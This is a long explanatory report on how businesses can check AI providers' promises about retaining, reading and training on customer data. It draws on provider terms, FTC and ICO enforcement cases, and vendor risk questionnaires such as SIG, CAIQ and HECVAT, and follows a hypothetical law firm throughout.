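# Verifying what AI providers do with customer data

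## What AI providers promise about customer data

Many businesses now run their documents, emails and conversations through AI models that other companies operate. These models process the text and return answers from servers the customer cannot see. The customer has only the provider's statements that it does not keep the text, that its staff do not read it, and that it does not train new models on it. Statements about what happens to customer inputs and outputs are data-handling claims. A buyer who wants to rely on one needs some reason to believe it beyond the provider's word.

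In a hypothetical case, a law firm buys an assistant that records its meetings and writes summaries of them. The seller is a small app vendor with no AI model of its own. Its software sends text through an API (application programming interface, a way for one program to call another) to a model provider, the company that runs the model. The app vendor also rents its servers from a cloud host. In practice one company may fill all of these roles, but here they are separate, and the law firm has a contract only with the app vendor.

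Law firms have a particular reason to care about these promises, because in US law attorney-client privilege protects communications between lawyer and client from disclosure only if the two keep them confidential. In *United States v. Heppner*, Rakoff (2026), a federal judge in New York, refused that protection to a fraud defendant who had worked out defence arguments with Claude, the publicly available chatbot of the AI company Anthropic. One ground was the privacy policy that Claude's users accept, under which Anthropic collected inputs and outputs, trained on them and could pass them to third parties. Other grounds were that Claude is not a lawyer and that the defendant's counsel had not told him to use it. Rakoff did not rule on law firms that use a business product. Such a firm has a stronger case, but it would have to argue confidentiality partly from its vendor's terms, so it needs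 them to be true. In December 2025, the New York City Bar Association's ethics committee issued a formal opinion on AI tools that record, transcribe and summarise client conversations, as the legal-profession site 2Civility reports.

### The path of one prompt

A partner at the law firm talks to a client by video about whether to settle a lawsuit. The assistant on the partner's laptop captures the audio and sends it to the app vendor's servers. Holland & Knight (2026), a US law firm, points out that information "once oral and ephemeral" may become a permanent, searchable record. A copy may also stay on the laptop. For example, Granola, which sells meeting-notes software, caches notes on the user's device so that they open quickly and offline.

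The app vendor then transcribes the speech itself or pays another company, a subprocessor, to do it. Every subprocessor adds servers on which a copy can remain. Granola promises to delete the audio from its own systems and those of third parties once transcription ends. It keeps notes and transcripts indefinitely unless the user deletes them or sets a period after which transcripts expire. These stored notes and transcripts form the app history, which is the main reason most users want the product. A lawyer, for example, may want to open last month's summary.

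The app vendor's software then assembles the prompt, the text that the model will receive, from an instruction to summarise, the hour's transcript, and perhaps passages from earlier meetings with the same client. It finds those passages by searching a vector store, a database that holds a numerical representation of each passage so that software can look text up by meaning. The app vendor can run this database itself or use one that the model provider offers. OpenAI keeps uploaded files and vector stores until its customer deletes them. Its customer here is the app vendor, and the law firm can't delete them itself because it has no account with the model provider.

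The prompt travels over an encrypted connection to the model provider, whose servers decrypt it and run the model. The provider may make several more copies at this point. An abuse-monitoring log holds prompts and outputs so that the provider can look for misuse. OpenAI keeps these logs for up to 30 days by default. Google Cloud keeps them for up to 90 days, though customers who have signed its master agreement are exempt. A prompt cache holds the intermediate numbers the model computed from a prompt, so that a later request with the same opening, such as a follow-up question about the same transcript, runs faster. According to Google Cloud's *Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform and zero data retention*, Google writes these numbers to durable storage for up to 24 hours for some of its models unless the customer turns the feature off.

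Staff may read prompts that automated checks flag. Microsoft, which runs OpenAI's models on its own cloud, says authorised employees look up individual requests by ID, from secured workstations, after a team manager has approved the access.

Many app vendors reach a model through a cloud host rather than through the company that developed it. Microsoft tells its customers that OpenAI has no access to their prompts. Amazon's cloud division, AWS, likewise does not pass content to the developers of the models it offers on its Bedrock service, according to its *Data retention*. For a few of those models, though, AWS itself keeps prompts and outputs for up to 30 days, and its staff may review them. A law firm that is told, accurately, that the model's developer receives nothing still doesn't know what the cloud host does with its data.

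The summary goes back to the app vendor, which stores it with the transcript, and the cloud host takes backups. If the app vendor later deletes the transcript, the data is not erased immediately. In a description from May 2024, Google Cloud says clearing data from active systems usually takes about two months, and it commits to finishing the whole process, including backups, within about 180 days. It can make some data unreadable sooner by destroying the encryption key. Any company on the path that builds models, including the app vendor, could also add the transcript to a training set, the body of text from which a model learns.

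### What the common claims mean

"Not used for training" means that the company does not use the text to adjust the weights (the internal numbers) of an AI model. A provider can still log every prompt for a month and let staff read some of them without breaking this promise. Promises also differ in wording. In *Business data privacy, security, and compliance*, OpenAI rules out "training or improving" its models with business data by default, though customers can opt in. Google Cloud promises not to "train or fine-tune" without permission, which leaves room for other uses. For example, when a customer lets the model consult Google Search, Google stores the resulting queries for up to three days and may use them for debugging. The promise also binds only the company that makes it. Under Granola's agreements, OpenAI and Anthropic may not train on its users' data, but Granola itself may by default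 use anonymised data from its Basic and Business plans to improve its own models.

Zero data retention (ZDR) is an arrangement under which the provider does not store prompts and outputs after processing the request, subject to stated exceptions. According to Anthropic's *API and data retention*, the company does not store them "at rest", meaning in lasting storage, once the API has returned its response. *Zero Data Retention in LLM-based Enterprise AI Assistants* (Shrivastava and Gupta, 2025) sets a stricter ideal, in which no trace of user data remains after the interaction. Commercial ZDR falls short of that ideal. Anthropic retains the results of its safety classifiers and may keep a chat for up to two years if its safety systems flag it. It also keeps whatever the law requires, for instance under a legal hold, a duty (often imposed by a court) to preserve data that the company would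 otherwise delete. OpenAI keeps any image that its scanner marks as possible child sexual abuse material, whatever the customer's settings. At both companies, ZDR does not cover some features, including stored files and batch jobs.

"Encrypted at rest and in transit" is the easiest claim for buyers to read too much into. Encryption in transit protects data from someone who taps the network between customer and provider, and encryption at rest protects it from someone who steals a disk. OpenAI names the usual standards, TLS 1.2 or higher for data in transit and AES-256 for data at rest. Neither protects the text from the provider, which normally holds the keys and must decrypt the prompt before an ordinary model can process it. *Mind the Trust Gap*, by Biderman, Narayan and Ré, describes messages to cloud models as sitting there in plain text, where they can be inspected or stored. Hardware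 isolation aims to close this gap. Without it, a provider could keep every transcript forever, read them all and train on them, and still truthfully advertise encryption at rest and in transit.

"No human access" nearly always means no access outside a list of exceptions. Zoom's *Data Governance and Privacy* has a typical list. It bars employees from accessing customer content unless the account's owner or administrator authorises it, or unless legal, safety, security or support reasons require it. The support exception is broad. The claim also doesn't limit what software can read. Microsoft lets approved customers turn off human review and the data storage used for it, but AI models may still check their prompts for abuse as they arrive.

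A promise to delete data after 30 days should specify which copy it covers and when the 30 days start. OpenAI's terms contain two different 30-day periods. The company keeps abuse-monitoring logs for up to 30 days after creating them, or longer if the law requires it or it needs to protect its services. It removes conversation threads in its Assistants API 30 days after the customer deletes them, and keeps them indefinitely if the customer never does.

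### How a vendor keeps one claim and breaks another

Suppose the app vendor's website reads "Powered by AI with zero data retention". The vendor's model provider honours a zero-data-retention (ZDR) arrangement, but the vendor's own database holds every transcript since the law firm signed up. The website's claim is accurate about the model provider, but the partner who thought it covered the client's conversation was wrong. A hacker could still steal the transcript of the settlement discussion, a curious employee could read it, or an opposing party could subpoena it.

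Large vendors have the same structure and document it. Zoom has ZDR in place with outside model providers, with limited exceptions for safety, but stores customers' content under the retention period of each Zoom service. An administrator can get meeting summaries without a lasting transcript by switching transcripts off or setting their retention to zero days, though a cloud recording can still generate and keep its own transcript. Shrivastava and Gupta describe a similar split at the business-software company Salesforce, whose agreements bar outside model providers from keeping prompts, while Salesforce itself can record the original prompt and the output in an audit trail. Shrivastava and Gupta worked from vendors' literature and tested nothing, so their account covers how the system is designed, not how it operates in practice.

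Providers can also restrict one kind of data handling without restricting another. Under OpenAI's Private Retention arrangement, the company keeps customer content in encrypted logs but excludes it from human review unless the law requires otherwise. Our app vendor might delete each transcript from its database on day 30, as promised, while the cloud host's backups keep it for months longer. Or the vendor might keep only the summaries but copy them into a training set.

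### Why "we do not keep it" is hard to prove

The claim that a company keeps no copy covers every disk, log and backup that it controls, and often those of its subprocessors as well. A single copy refutes it. If the law firm asks the app vendor for an export of its account and finds in it a transcript that the vendor had reported deleted, the argument is over for that transcript. (The firm does have to check that the file came from the vendor and not from the partner's laptop, and that no stated exception covers it.)

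An empty export is much less conclusive, because the provider may hold data that the customer cannot retrieve. On one AWS interface, for example, a customer can set an option named "store" to false, but for some models AWS may still keep the data for safety review. The customer cannot retrieve the stored response through that interface. AWS warns customers about this and offers a separate setting that guarantees zero retention. Without the warning, a customer could not have detected the storage by requesting the response, because the result is the same whether or not AWS kept the data.

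A little arithmetic gives the size of the problem. Let *p* be the buyer's initial probability that the vendor keeps copies, and *d* the chance that a given test would find a copy if one existed. After a test that finds nothing, the probability becomes

*p*(1 − *d*) / (*p*(1 − *d*) + 1 − *p*).

If a buyer initially puts the chance that a provider has kept a copy of its data at 20%, and a test finds no copy, that estimate should fall to about 18% if the test had a one-in-ten chance of finding an existing copy, or about 2% if it had a nine-in-ten chance. The result depends heavily on this detection probability, *d*, which an outside buyer seldom knows because it depends on how the provider has laid out its storage. Training is even harder to detect than storage because the text no longer has to exist as a file, and at most it leaves indirect traces in how the model behaves.

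A search also can't rule out later changes. Even a complete search of every server on Monday would miss a log that an engineer turned on the next day.

### Deceit, error and changed terms

A data-handling claim can be false because the company lies. The app vendor keeps transcripts, perhaps to build a model from them, and knowingly tells the law firm that it does not. Anything the vendor writes or fills in itself gives the law firm very little protection against such a lie.

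A vendor can also give a client false assurances by mistake. Suppose the app vendor has zero data retention (ZDR) with Anthropic, and an engineer moves a backlog of summaries to batch processing. Batch jobs fall outside ZDR, and Anthropic keeps them for 29 days. Nothing warns the engineer, and Anthropic tells ZDR customers not to rely on the API to block features that the arrangement does not cover. This is a design choice, since the same API does refuse most uncovered features for customers under Anthropic's arrangement for US health data. ZDR also applies to one organisation at a time, so it would not cover a new account that the vendor opened for its European clients. On AWS, the retention setting applies to one region at a time, so it does not carry over to a new region. In all these cases, the vendor's managers would sincerely give the law firm wrong answers, and the firm would need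 to look at the configuration rather than ask them again.

Finally, a claim that was true can become false when the provider changes its terms. For example, Anthropic made 30-day retention a condition of using its most capable models from June 2026, even for ZDR customers. OpenAI reserves the right to withdraw ZDR from a customer for particular models and promises written notice in advance. The notice goes to the affected customer, which in the example is the app vendor. Whether the law firm hears of it depends on the vendor's contract and diligence.

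### Three questions for any evidence

Because claims fail in these different ways, a buyer should ask who produced each piece of evidence and which system, claim and period it covers, whether the evidence is a sentence in an email or a cryptographic proof.

Customers whom Microsoft has approved to turn off abuse monitoring can check that prompt storage for that purpose is off by looking in the settings of their AI resource for an entry called "ContentLogging" with the value "false". Because Microsoft produces this evidence about itself, the check would reveal an approval that nobody had carried out, but not a lie by Microsoft. The entry covers only abuse-monitoring storage on that one resource at the moment someone looks. It doesn't cover conversation history that the app vendor has chosen to store with Microsoft, or the app vendor's own database.

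A provider's promise about customer data can expire on a set date. Under AWS's *Amazon Bedrock abuse detection*, eligible customers get zero retention on certain models only through 31 December 2026, after which AWS will keep all their traffic for up to 30 days. Buyers can also overlook that a promise may not cover earlier use of their data. When a Granola user opts out of model training, the opt-out applies only from that day, and the company concedes that it "can't guarantee" that it made no use of the anonymised data before then.

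## Cases where statements about customer data proved false or misleading

Much of the public record of broken data-handling promises comes from the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices unfair and deceptive business practices under Section 5 of the FTC Act. Even a sincere statement counts as deceptive if it is wrong and likely to mislead reasonable customers about something that matters to their decisions. An app vendor whose engineer accidentally moves summaries out of a zero-data-retention arrangement could therefore face the same charge as one that lied. The FTC applies the law on behalf of consumers and of small businesses that buy services.

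Most of these cases never go to trial. The FTC files a complaint when it has "reason to believe" that a company is breaking the law, and by then the two sides have often agreed to settle. The company accepts an order that restricts its future conduct and usually neither admits nor denies the allegations. All seven FTC cases below ended in settlements without an admission of wrongdoing, so their details are allegations unless the company conceded a fact elsewhere. The allegations are still some evidence, because the FTC can compel a company to hand over internal documents that no customer or journalist would see. But a company may settle even when the FTC's case is weak, because fighting it would cost more.

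### OkCupid and the three million photos

The dating service OkCupid told users it would share their personal information only as its privacy policy described, or after telling them and letting them opt out. The policy listed service providers, business partners and companies in the same corporate family as possible recipients. In a March 2026 complaint, the FTC alleged that OkCupid had given an outside company nearly three million user photos, along with location and other information, without telling users or letting them opt out. The law firm McDermott's *FTC swipes right on consumer protection* (2026) dates the sharing to 2014.

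The recipient fit none of the categories in the policy. According to the FTC, it had no business relationship with OkCupid and asked for the data because OkCupid's founders had invested in it. The FTC's announcement does not name the company, but *Dallas Feds Turn Up Heat as OkCupid Cuts FTC Deal* (2026), from the local news site Hoodline, identifies it as Clarifai, which develops facial-recognition software. OkCupid set no contractual limits on what Clarifai could do with the photos, so it had no terms to enforce afterwards. A customer who asked for a list of subprocessors would probably not have learned about the transfer, because a company that receives data as a favour to investors is unlikely to be listed.

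The transfer became public in July 2019, when *The New York Times*, citing Clarifai's chief executive, reported that Clarifai had built a database of faces from OkCupid images. The FTC alleges that OkCupid responded to press coverage, probably of this story, by telling reporters and users that it was not involved with Clarifai. The FTC also alleges that OkCupid and its affiliate Match Group Americas had concealed the sharing since September 2014, partly by trying to obstruct the investigation. The FTC had to go to court to make OkCupid comply with its demand for information.

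The proposed settlement would permanently bar OkCupid and Match from misrepresenting how they collect, use, share or delete personal information, or what their privacy controls do. The FTC announced no payment and no order for Clarifai to delete anything. The FTC generally cannot fine a company for a first violation of Section 5 alone. The companies admitted no wrongdoing, and the settlement still needed a judge's approval when the FTC announced it.

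### CMG's "Active Listening"

Cox Media Group (CMG), a US media and marketing company, falsely told business buyers that it was collecting sensitive data. In 2023 it began selling small businesses a service called Active Listening, according to the trade site PPC Land's *FTC orders Cox Media Group to pay $880,000*. CMG claimed that an algorithm picked up conversations from phones, televisions and smart speakers, and that it used these conversations to target advertisements at people in the buyer's area. The law firm Frankfurt Kurnit's *The FTC's Active Listening Settlements* quotes a line from CMG's websites: "Don't Just Know What They're Searching For — Know What They're Talking About."

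The FTC alleged in May 2026 that the service, Active Listening, used no voice data. It said that CMG and two smaller firms, MindSift and 1010 Digital Works, were reselling email lists bought from data brokers at a large markup, and that the advertisements did not reliably reach the areas customers had chosen. According to the FTC, the three companies also told buyers that consumers had opted in, but they had asked nobody and were counting people's acceptance of an app's mandatory terms of service as consent. The FTC does not regard that as opt-in consent to a service that records people at home. It added that if Active Listening had worked as advertised, collecting the voice data without adequate consent would have broken the law.

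The complaints against MindSift and 1010 Digital Works contain a second charge that matters to anyone who buys through a chain of suppliers. The FTC alleged that the two firms gave CMG the means to deceive its customers, including sales pitches, marketing materials and answers to customers' questions. A small business that asked CMG a question could therefore receive an answer written by a supplier. Similarly, if the law firm in the hypothetical case asks the app vendor whether its data is kept, the vendor may copy its reply from the model provider's brochure. That reply would not independently confirm the provider's claim.

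In December 2023, the news site 404 Media reported that CMG claimed in its marketing to be listening. That reporting could establish what CMG told its customers, but finding out that the product was a set of email lists required examining what CMG actually bought and sold. The FTC's complaints provided that account about two and a half years later.

CMG agreed to pay $880,000 and the other two firms $25,000 each, which the FTC will use to compensate CMG's customers. The final orders are dated 26 August 2026 and last twenty years (Fernandez, 2026, *FTC locks Cox Media Group's fake Active Listening ad product*). The companies neither admitted nor denied the allegations, according to PPC Land's *Cox Media Group faces 20 years of FTC oversight*. The orders forbid false statements about the collection and use of voice data, which they define to include transcripts, so a company can't excuse a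 false statement by saying it deleted the audio and kept only the text. Each violation of a final order can carry a penalty of up to $53,088, so the FTC can punish a second deception much more heavily than the first.

### Earlier cases, 2020 to 2023

Among the older cases, Zoom's most resembles a law firm's purchase because Zoom made its claims to business customers. The company advertised "end-to-end" encryption, which ordinarily means that only the participants in a call hold the keys. In a November 2020 complaint, the FTC alleged that Zoom had made this claim since at least 2016 while holding keys that could have let it access customers' meetings. Zoom had repeated the claim in compliance guides for healthcare organisations and in replies to customers who asked. The FTC also alleged that Zoom stored some recordings unencrypted on its servers for up to 60 days, although it had told users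 that it encrypted them as soon as a meeting ended.

*The Intercept* exposed Zoom's misleading encryption claim on 31 March 2020, and the next day Zoom acknowledged that its use of "end-to-end encryption" differed from the commonly accepted definition. Within days, Citizen Lab, a research group at the University of Toronto, examined Zoom's software and found weaker encryption than the company advertised. Zoom's settlement with the FTC required a security programme and independent assessments every two years, but no payment. The FTC approved it by three votes to two, and the dissenting commissioners objected that it did nothing for the customers Zoom had misled.

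Everalbum, which ran a photo-storage app called Ever, told users that it would not apply face recognition to their photos unless they turned the feature on. The FTC alleged in January 2021 that the feature was on by default for most users, who could not turn it off until April 2019. Between September 2017 and August 2019, the company also combined faces from users' photos with public datasets to develop its face-recognition technology, which it sold to business customers. In May 2019, NBC News reported the use of customers' photos.

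The FTC also alleged that Everalbum had promised to delete the photos of people who deactivated their accounts, but had deleted none of them until at least October 2019. Users would have struggled to discover this themselves. The settlement required Everalbum to delete those photos and the models and algorithms it had developed with users' photos. This remedy goes further than a ban on future misstatements because the company loses what it gained by breaking its promise.

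GoodRx, which offers discounts on prescription drugs, told users that it would never share their health information with advertisers. In February 2023 the FTC accused it of passing details of users' medications and health conditions to companies including Facebook and Google, and GoodRx agreed to pay a $1.5 million penalty. The FTC could demand a penalty because it also accused GoodRx of breaking a separate rule that requires companies to notify people of health-data breaches. *Consumer Reports* had described the sharing three years earlier after examining the data that GoodRx sent to other companies.

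The online counselling service BetterHelp agreed in March 2023 to pay $7.8 million, mostly to refund customers. The FTC alleged that it had broken its privacy promises by giving Facebook, Snapchat and others customers' email addresses and information from a questionnaire about their mental health. *Jezebel* had reported on its data sharing in February 2020. According to the complaint, BetterHelp largely left a recent graduate with no marketing experience and little training in protecting health information to decide which customer data to upload to Facebook. If so, the managers who wrote the promises may never have discussed them with the employee who broke them.

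In May 2023, Amazon settled FTC allegations about its voice assistant, Alexa. Amazon had told users that they could delete their voice recordings. The FTC alleged that when parents asked Amazon to delete what their children had said, it did not remove the transcripts from all of its databases. The FTC also alleged that Amazon kept children's recordings for longer than it needed them and used them to improve its algorithms. The technology site CNET had reported in May 2019 that transcripts could remain after users deleted the audio, and a coalition of children's advocates complained to the FTC that month. Amazon later confirmed to a US senator that it could retain some records after a deletion. It paid $25 million under a children's privacy law and denied breaking the law. The partner at the law firm could run into the same problem by deleting a recording in the assistant's menu and assuming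 that this also deletes the text.

### The FTC's warning to AI companies

In January 2024 the FTC's technology staff applied this reasoning to companies that sell access to their AI models through an API. Their post, *AI Companies: Uphold Your Privacy and Confidentiality Commitments*, noted that these companies have a standing motive to break their promises, because customers' data could help improve their models, and that business customers may reveal confidential information in their prompts. The staff warned that a provider may be breaking the law if it promises not to train on customer data and then does so, directly or through a workaround. The warning covered promises in marketing and on online marketplaces as well as in terms of service, and also failures to disclose important facts. They added that the FTC had made companies, including Everalbum, delete models built with unlawfully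 obtained data.

A second staff post, in February 2024, said that a company may be acting unfairly or deceptively if it collects data under one privacy policy and then quietly rewrites the policy so that it can train AI on that data. In the law firm's case, this would cover an app vendor that promised in its first year not to train on transcripts and dropped the promise in its second. The posts set out the staff's view of existing law and create no new duties. None of the seven settlements here tested that view against a model provider accused of training on business customers' prompts.

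### Ten AI developers and the UK regulator

The UK's Information Commissioner's Office (ICO) enforces data protection law, which requires companies to be open about how they use personal data and to have a lawful reason for using it. A company can breach this law by saying too little, even if everything it says is true. In December 2024, the ICO's executive director of regulatory risk wrote in *Generative AI developers, it's time to tell people* (Almond, 2024) that the office had found "a serious lack of transparency" in the industry, especially about training data. In 2025 the ICO began supervising eleven developers. It chose them for their risk of breaking the rules, share of the UK market and use of higher-risk training data, according to *ICO secures data protection changes from 10 AI developers, turns to agents* (Stan, 2026).

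On 8 October 2026 the ICO announced that ten of the eleven had changed their practices or committed to doing so: Amazon, Anthropic, Apple, Cohere, DeepSeek, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and Stability AI. It had paused its work with the eleventh, xAI, after opening a formal investigation into its Grok chatbot. The changes are clearer information about how personal data is used, better ways for people to exercise their legal rights, and tougher assessments of safeguards.

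Two of the changes are public in some detail, and both are to documents. Privacy Laws & Business' *ICO makes ten leading AI companies change course* (2026) reports that Anthropic has updated its privacy policy for people who do not use its products, so that it explains why the company processes personal data at each stage of developing a model. It also reports that Apple has committed to expanding its privacy documentation, including the assessment in which it weighs its own interest in the data against people's rights. Apple has said it will describe why it processes training data, what safety measures it takes and which filters it uses to exclude data.

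In the accounts by Privacy Laws & Business, Stan and Poireault (2026, *Major AI Firms Pledge Data Protection Changes Following ICO Push*), none of the ten changes involves a false statement by a developer. Poireault reports that the ICO requires developers to identify a lawful basis for training on personal data, explain what they do, let people exercise their rights and show that their safeguards reduce risk. Jameson, in *Mind the gap*, adds that the ICO also examined whether models themselves contain personal data and how developers handle sensitive categories such as health information. These issues mostly concern the people whose data ends up in a training set, so a business learns little from them about whether its own prompts end up there.

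The ICO's intervention does give buyers fuller documents to compare with a vendor's other statements, and the ICO is monitoring whether the developers keep their commitments. It had secured earlier changes in the same way. The ICO's *We're influencing change to AI products and services* (January 2026) credited the office's work with changes to generative AI products at Microsoft, LinkedIn and Meta. It also listed stopping companies from processing data until they could meet their legal obligations among the office's results.

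### The LinkedIn lawsuit

LinkedIn, the professional network owned by Microsoft, also faced an accusation that did not hold up. In September 2024 it updated its privacy policy to cover the use of members' data for training AI and added a setting that let them opt out. It warned that the setting would not affect past training. In January 2025 Alessandro De La Torre, a LinkedIn user, filed a proposed class action in California. He accused the company of breaking its privacy promises to paying subscribers by sharing their private messages with third parties to train generative AI models.

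De La Torre withdrew the suit nine days after filing it, before any judge had ruled on it, though headlines described it as dismissed. Insurance Journal's *LinkedIn Lawsuit Over Use of Customer Data for AI Models Is Dismissed* (2025) reports that he filed a notice of dismissal "without prejudice", which leaves him free to sue again. His lawyer, Eli Wade-Scott, said that LinkedIn had shown the plaintiff's side evidence that it did not use private messages in this way, according to MT Newswires' *Microsoft's LinkedIn Privacy Violation Lawsuit on Customer Data Is Dismissed* (2025). LinkedIn had denied the accusation throughout, and MediaPost's *LinkedIn User Withdraws Privacy Suit Over Messages* quotes Sarah Wright, a LinkedIn vice-president, calling the suit "baseless".

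Wade-Scott, the lawyer who had just sued LinkedIn, had good reason to doubt its evidence, so his concession is stronger support than the company's own denial. But neither side explained publicly what the evidence was, so other subscribers had to trust his judgment of it. He also kept some of his criticism, telling reporters that LinkedIn's late disclosures had left consumers "rightly concerned". The plaintiff was right that the terms had changed and that LinkedIn had admitted some training had already happened, but the evidence did not support his conclusion about private messages. A buyer who reads an alarming sentence in a vendor's new privacy policy can make the same mistake.

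### Who found out, and how long it took

The table gives the first prominent public exposure of each case. The first interval starts at the earliest date in the FTC's allegations, or at the product's launch where that date is clearer. Most figures are approximate.

| Case | Who brought it to light | Time until exposure | From exposure to FTC settlement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zoom | Journalists (*The Intercept*), then researchers (Citizen Lab) | Almost 4 years | 7 months |
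| Everalbum | Journalists (NBC News); the FTC for the failure to delete | 20 months | 20 months |
| GoodRx | Journalists and testers (*Consumer Reports*) | At least 2 years | 3 years |
| BetterHelp | Journalists (*Jezebel*) | At least 2½ years | 3 years |
| Amazon Alexa | Journalists (CNET) and children's advocates | 1 year | 4 years |
| OkCupid | Journalists (*The New York Times*), from the recipient's chief executive | Almost 5 years | More than 6½ years |
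| CMG | Journalists (404 Media) for the marketing; the FTC for the falsehood | Under 1 year for the marketing; about 3 for the falsehood | 2½ years |
| LinkedIn | A customer, whose accusation collapsed | Not applicable | None; suit withdrawn after 9 days |

Journalists appear in all seven FTC cases. No business customer in these cases caught its supplier through the ordinary checks a buyer makes before signing a contract. Zoom's healthcare customers had compliance guides and written answers to their questions, but both contained the same false claim as Zoom's advertisements.

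The journalists usually had evidence they could examine from outside the companies. Zoom's software ran on users' own computers, and GoodRx's website and app sent data to advertising companies from users' own devices. In OkCupid's case, a recipient of the photos talked. An app vendor that copied the law firm's transcripts from one of its own servers into a training set would leave no such evidence. Everalbum's failure to delete photos was similarly hidden, and it came out only after an investigator with legal powers looked inside the company.

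The delays in the table probably understate how long false claims last, because the table includes only cases that somebody discovered. A false claim that began in 2018 and remains undiscovered is missing from the table, and if somebody exposes it in 2030, it will have lasted longer than any case listed.

For the same reason, nobody can calculate from these cases how common misrepresentation is. Suppose *N* companies make data-handling claims, a fraction *m* of them make false ones, and each false claim has a probability *c* of leading to a public FTC case. The expected number of cases is then *N* × *m* × *c*. Assume there are seven cases and, purely for illustration, 10,000 companies. If half of false claims lead to a public case, about 14 companies (0.14%) have made one. If one in a hundred does, about 700 companies (7%) have. Seven cases are consistent with both figures, and no one has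 a good estimate of *c*.

The sample is also uneven. Most of these cases involve widely used consumer products, which attract more reporters than a small legal software vendor does. All seven come from one national regulator's longer list of privacy cases. They leave out falsified evidence, such as the audit reports that the compliance start-up Delve is accused of faking. They also leave out deletion promises that someone else overrode, as when a US court ordered OpenAI in 2025 to preserve ChatGPT logs that it would otherwise have deleted. None of the seven involves a model provider that trained on business customers' prompts after promising not to. Providers may be keeping this promise, or outsiders may have had no way to catch them breaking it.

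## Vendor questionnaires and published policies

Buyers with many suppliers routinely question them, as Zoom's healthcare customers did, using a third-party risk questionnaire. The supplier answers anywhere from about a hundred to nearly two thousand questions about itself. The law firm could send one to its app vendor, but the accuracy of the answers would depend on how much the person filling it in knew and how candid they were.

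### Sending, answering, scoring, renewing

A buyer's security or purchasing staff usually start by judging how much harm the purchase could do. Staff using the University of Memphis template, *Third-Party Vendor Data Security & Privacy Review*, record what data the vendor will handle, rate the risk as high, medium or low, and send the vendor the questions. They file the answers with supporting documents such as a SOC 2 report (an accounting firm's report on a company's controls). Some buyers make this compulsory. The University of Massachusetts system, for example, requires a completed questionnaire from every supplier whose product contains AI.

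One contact person at the vendor normally handles the reply. ServiceNow's *Using the SIG questionnaire for a risk assessment* (2026) describes risk-management software in which that person can fill in a form or upload a spreadsheet completed earlier. Reusing old answers is tempting because the work is tedious, and the reference site State of AI estimates that manual completion takes 20 to 40 hours. At the law firm's app vendor, the contact might be a salesperson who has never opened the settings of the model provider account.

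Software now drafts many of these answers. *What is your AI data retention policy?* (2026), a sample answer from Wolfia, which sells such software, advises vendors to confirm that the model provider's retention is "set to zero or the shortest available window". For Anthropic's most capable models, the shortest window has been 30 days since June 2026. An app vendor could therefore use Wolfia's wording truthfully whether its provider kept the law firm's transcripts for 30 days or not at all.

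The buyer then grades the reply. Shared Assessments (2026), the membership organisation behind one of the main questionnaires, has a web tool that compares completed responses and highlights mismatches. But grading can favour the wrong vendor. A company that admits to keeping abuse-monitoring logs for 30 days may score lower than one that keeps the same logs, has forgotten about them and answers "no retention". Buyers are also starting to use AI to read the replies. In August 2026 EDUCAUSE (2026), a US association for technology in higher education, ran an online session on using generative AI to analyse vendors' answers and write follow-up questions. A model can catch evasive or contradictory answers, but it cannot check them against the vendor's database.

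Many buyers repeat the questionnaire every year. ServiceNow, promoting its own AI drafting tool, complains that these refreshes make people re-enter the same information. An annual schedule also leaves long gaps between answers. If the law firm had sent its questions in January 2026, it would not have learned of Anthropic's June change until January 2027, unless the app vendor told it sooner.

### SIG, CAIQ and HECVAT

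A company licence for the Standardized Information Gathering questionnaire (SIG) costs $7,000 a year, according to Shared Assessments' *SIG EV Questionnaire*, and the questions cover 21 areas, including AI. State of AI counts 128 questions in the short version of the 2026 edition, 627 in the middle one and 1,936 in the longest.

The 2026 edition ties the SIG to ISO 42001, the international standard for managing AI systems. Shared Assessments' *Coming Soon* says this covers data collection, model training, deployment and monitoring. The list suits companies that build models better than those that rent them, and it does not mention prompts or how long they are kept. The law firm would need to check that the version it sends covers prompts and their retention. Mitratech's *SIG 2026* also reports new questions about a vendor's own critical suppliers, which matter more to a firm whose transcripts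 pass through several companies. Mitratech sells risk software that includes the SIG and promises buyers a "visible, assessable metric" of AI risk, but that metric would be based on what vendors write about themselves.

The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, publishes the Consensus Assessments Initiative Questionnaire (CAIQ). Version 4.1 came out in January 2026 with 283 questions (Skoutaris, *CCM v4.1 Transition Timeline*, 2026), which the Alliance's *Cloud Controls Matrix and CAIQ v4.1* (2026) describes as "yes/no". Vendors can post their answers in the Alliance's public registry. OpenAI joined the registry in April 2024 and updated its entry in June 2025 (Cloud Security Alliance, *STAR Registry Listing for OpenAI API, ChatGPT Enterprise, ChatGPT Teams, ChatGPT Edu*, 2024). The entry is a self-assessment against an older version of the CAIQ. The Alliance also offers an optional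 AI service that scores submissions and awards a badge to those that pass.

The Alliance has a separate questionnaire for AI products, the AI-CAIQ, which it updated in June 2026. Virtualization Review's *Cloud Security AI Controls Matrix Turns AI Governance Into Assessment Framework* (2026) reports that the questionnaire has 320 questions based on 247 controls (safeguards a company should have in place). The controls distinguish the company that trains the model from the one that builds an application on it, as the law firm needs. Vendors can also justify their answers and supply evidence in a separate section, according to the Cloud Security Alliance's *AI Consensus Assessments Initiative Questionnaire (AI-CAIQ) v1.1* (2026).

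The controls are still loosely worded. The retention control requires companies to manage data retention "in accordance with business requirements, applicable laws and regulations", so a vendor whose business requirement is to keep every transcript for ever could claim to comply. The Cloud Security Alliance's *AICMv1.1 Auditing Guidelines for AI Customers (AIC)* (2026) are more demanding, since they direct auditors to check that a customer's AI data policies explicitly cover model inputs, outputs, training logs and prompt history. Other controls call for a document showing where data goes, reviewed at least yearly, and for disclosure of subprocessors before they handle personal data. But the guidelines also list "provider security questionnaires" as possible evidence that a customer has verified physical security at its providers' data centres, although a questionnaire shows an auditor only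 that the customer asked.

Universities have their own questionnaire, the Higher Education Community Vendor Assessment Toolkit (HECVAT), which EDUCAUSE produced with two other higher-education bodies, Internet2 and REN-ISAC. Version 4 has 321 questions, 32 of them about AI, according to State of AI. One question is whether the AI retains the institution's data after processing it. HECVAT Pro's *AI Data Retention Practices*, part of an independent guide for vendors, warns that companies may claim "no retention" while their AI subprocessors keep the data. Another question is whether what users enter influences the model. HECVAT Pro's *User Data Training & Model Influence* says vendors often forget about fine-tuning and feedback loops when answering it.

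Both questions have a weight of 5 out of 10 in HECVAT Pro. A vendor could do badly on both and still reach a respectable total, so a reviewer who cares about transcripts has to read these answers individually. Universities and their vendors can use the HECVAT without charge. Other buyers, including law firms, need permission, according to EDUCAUSE's *Higher Education Community Vendor Assessment Toolkit*.

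### How much a "yes" is worth

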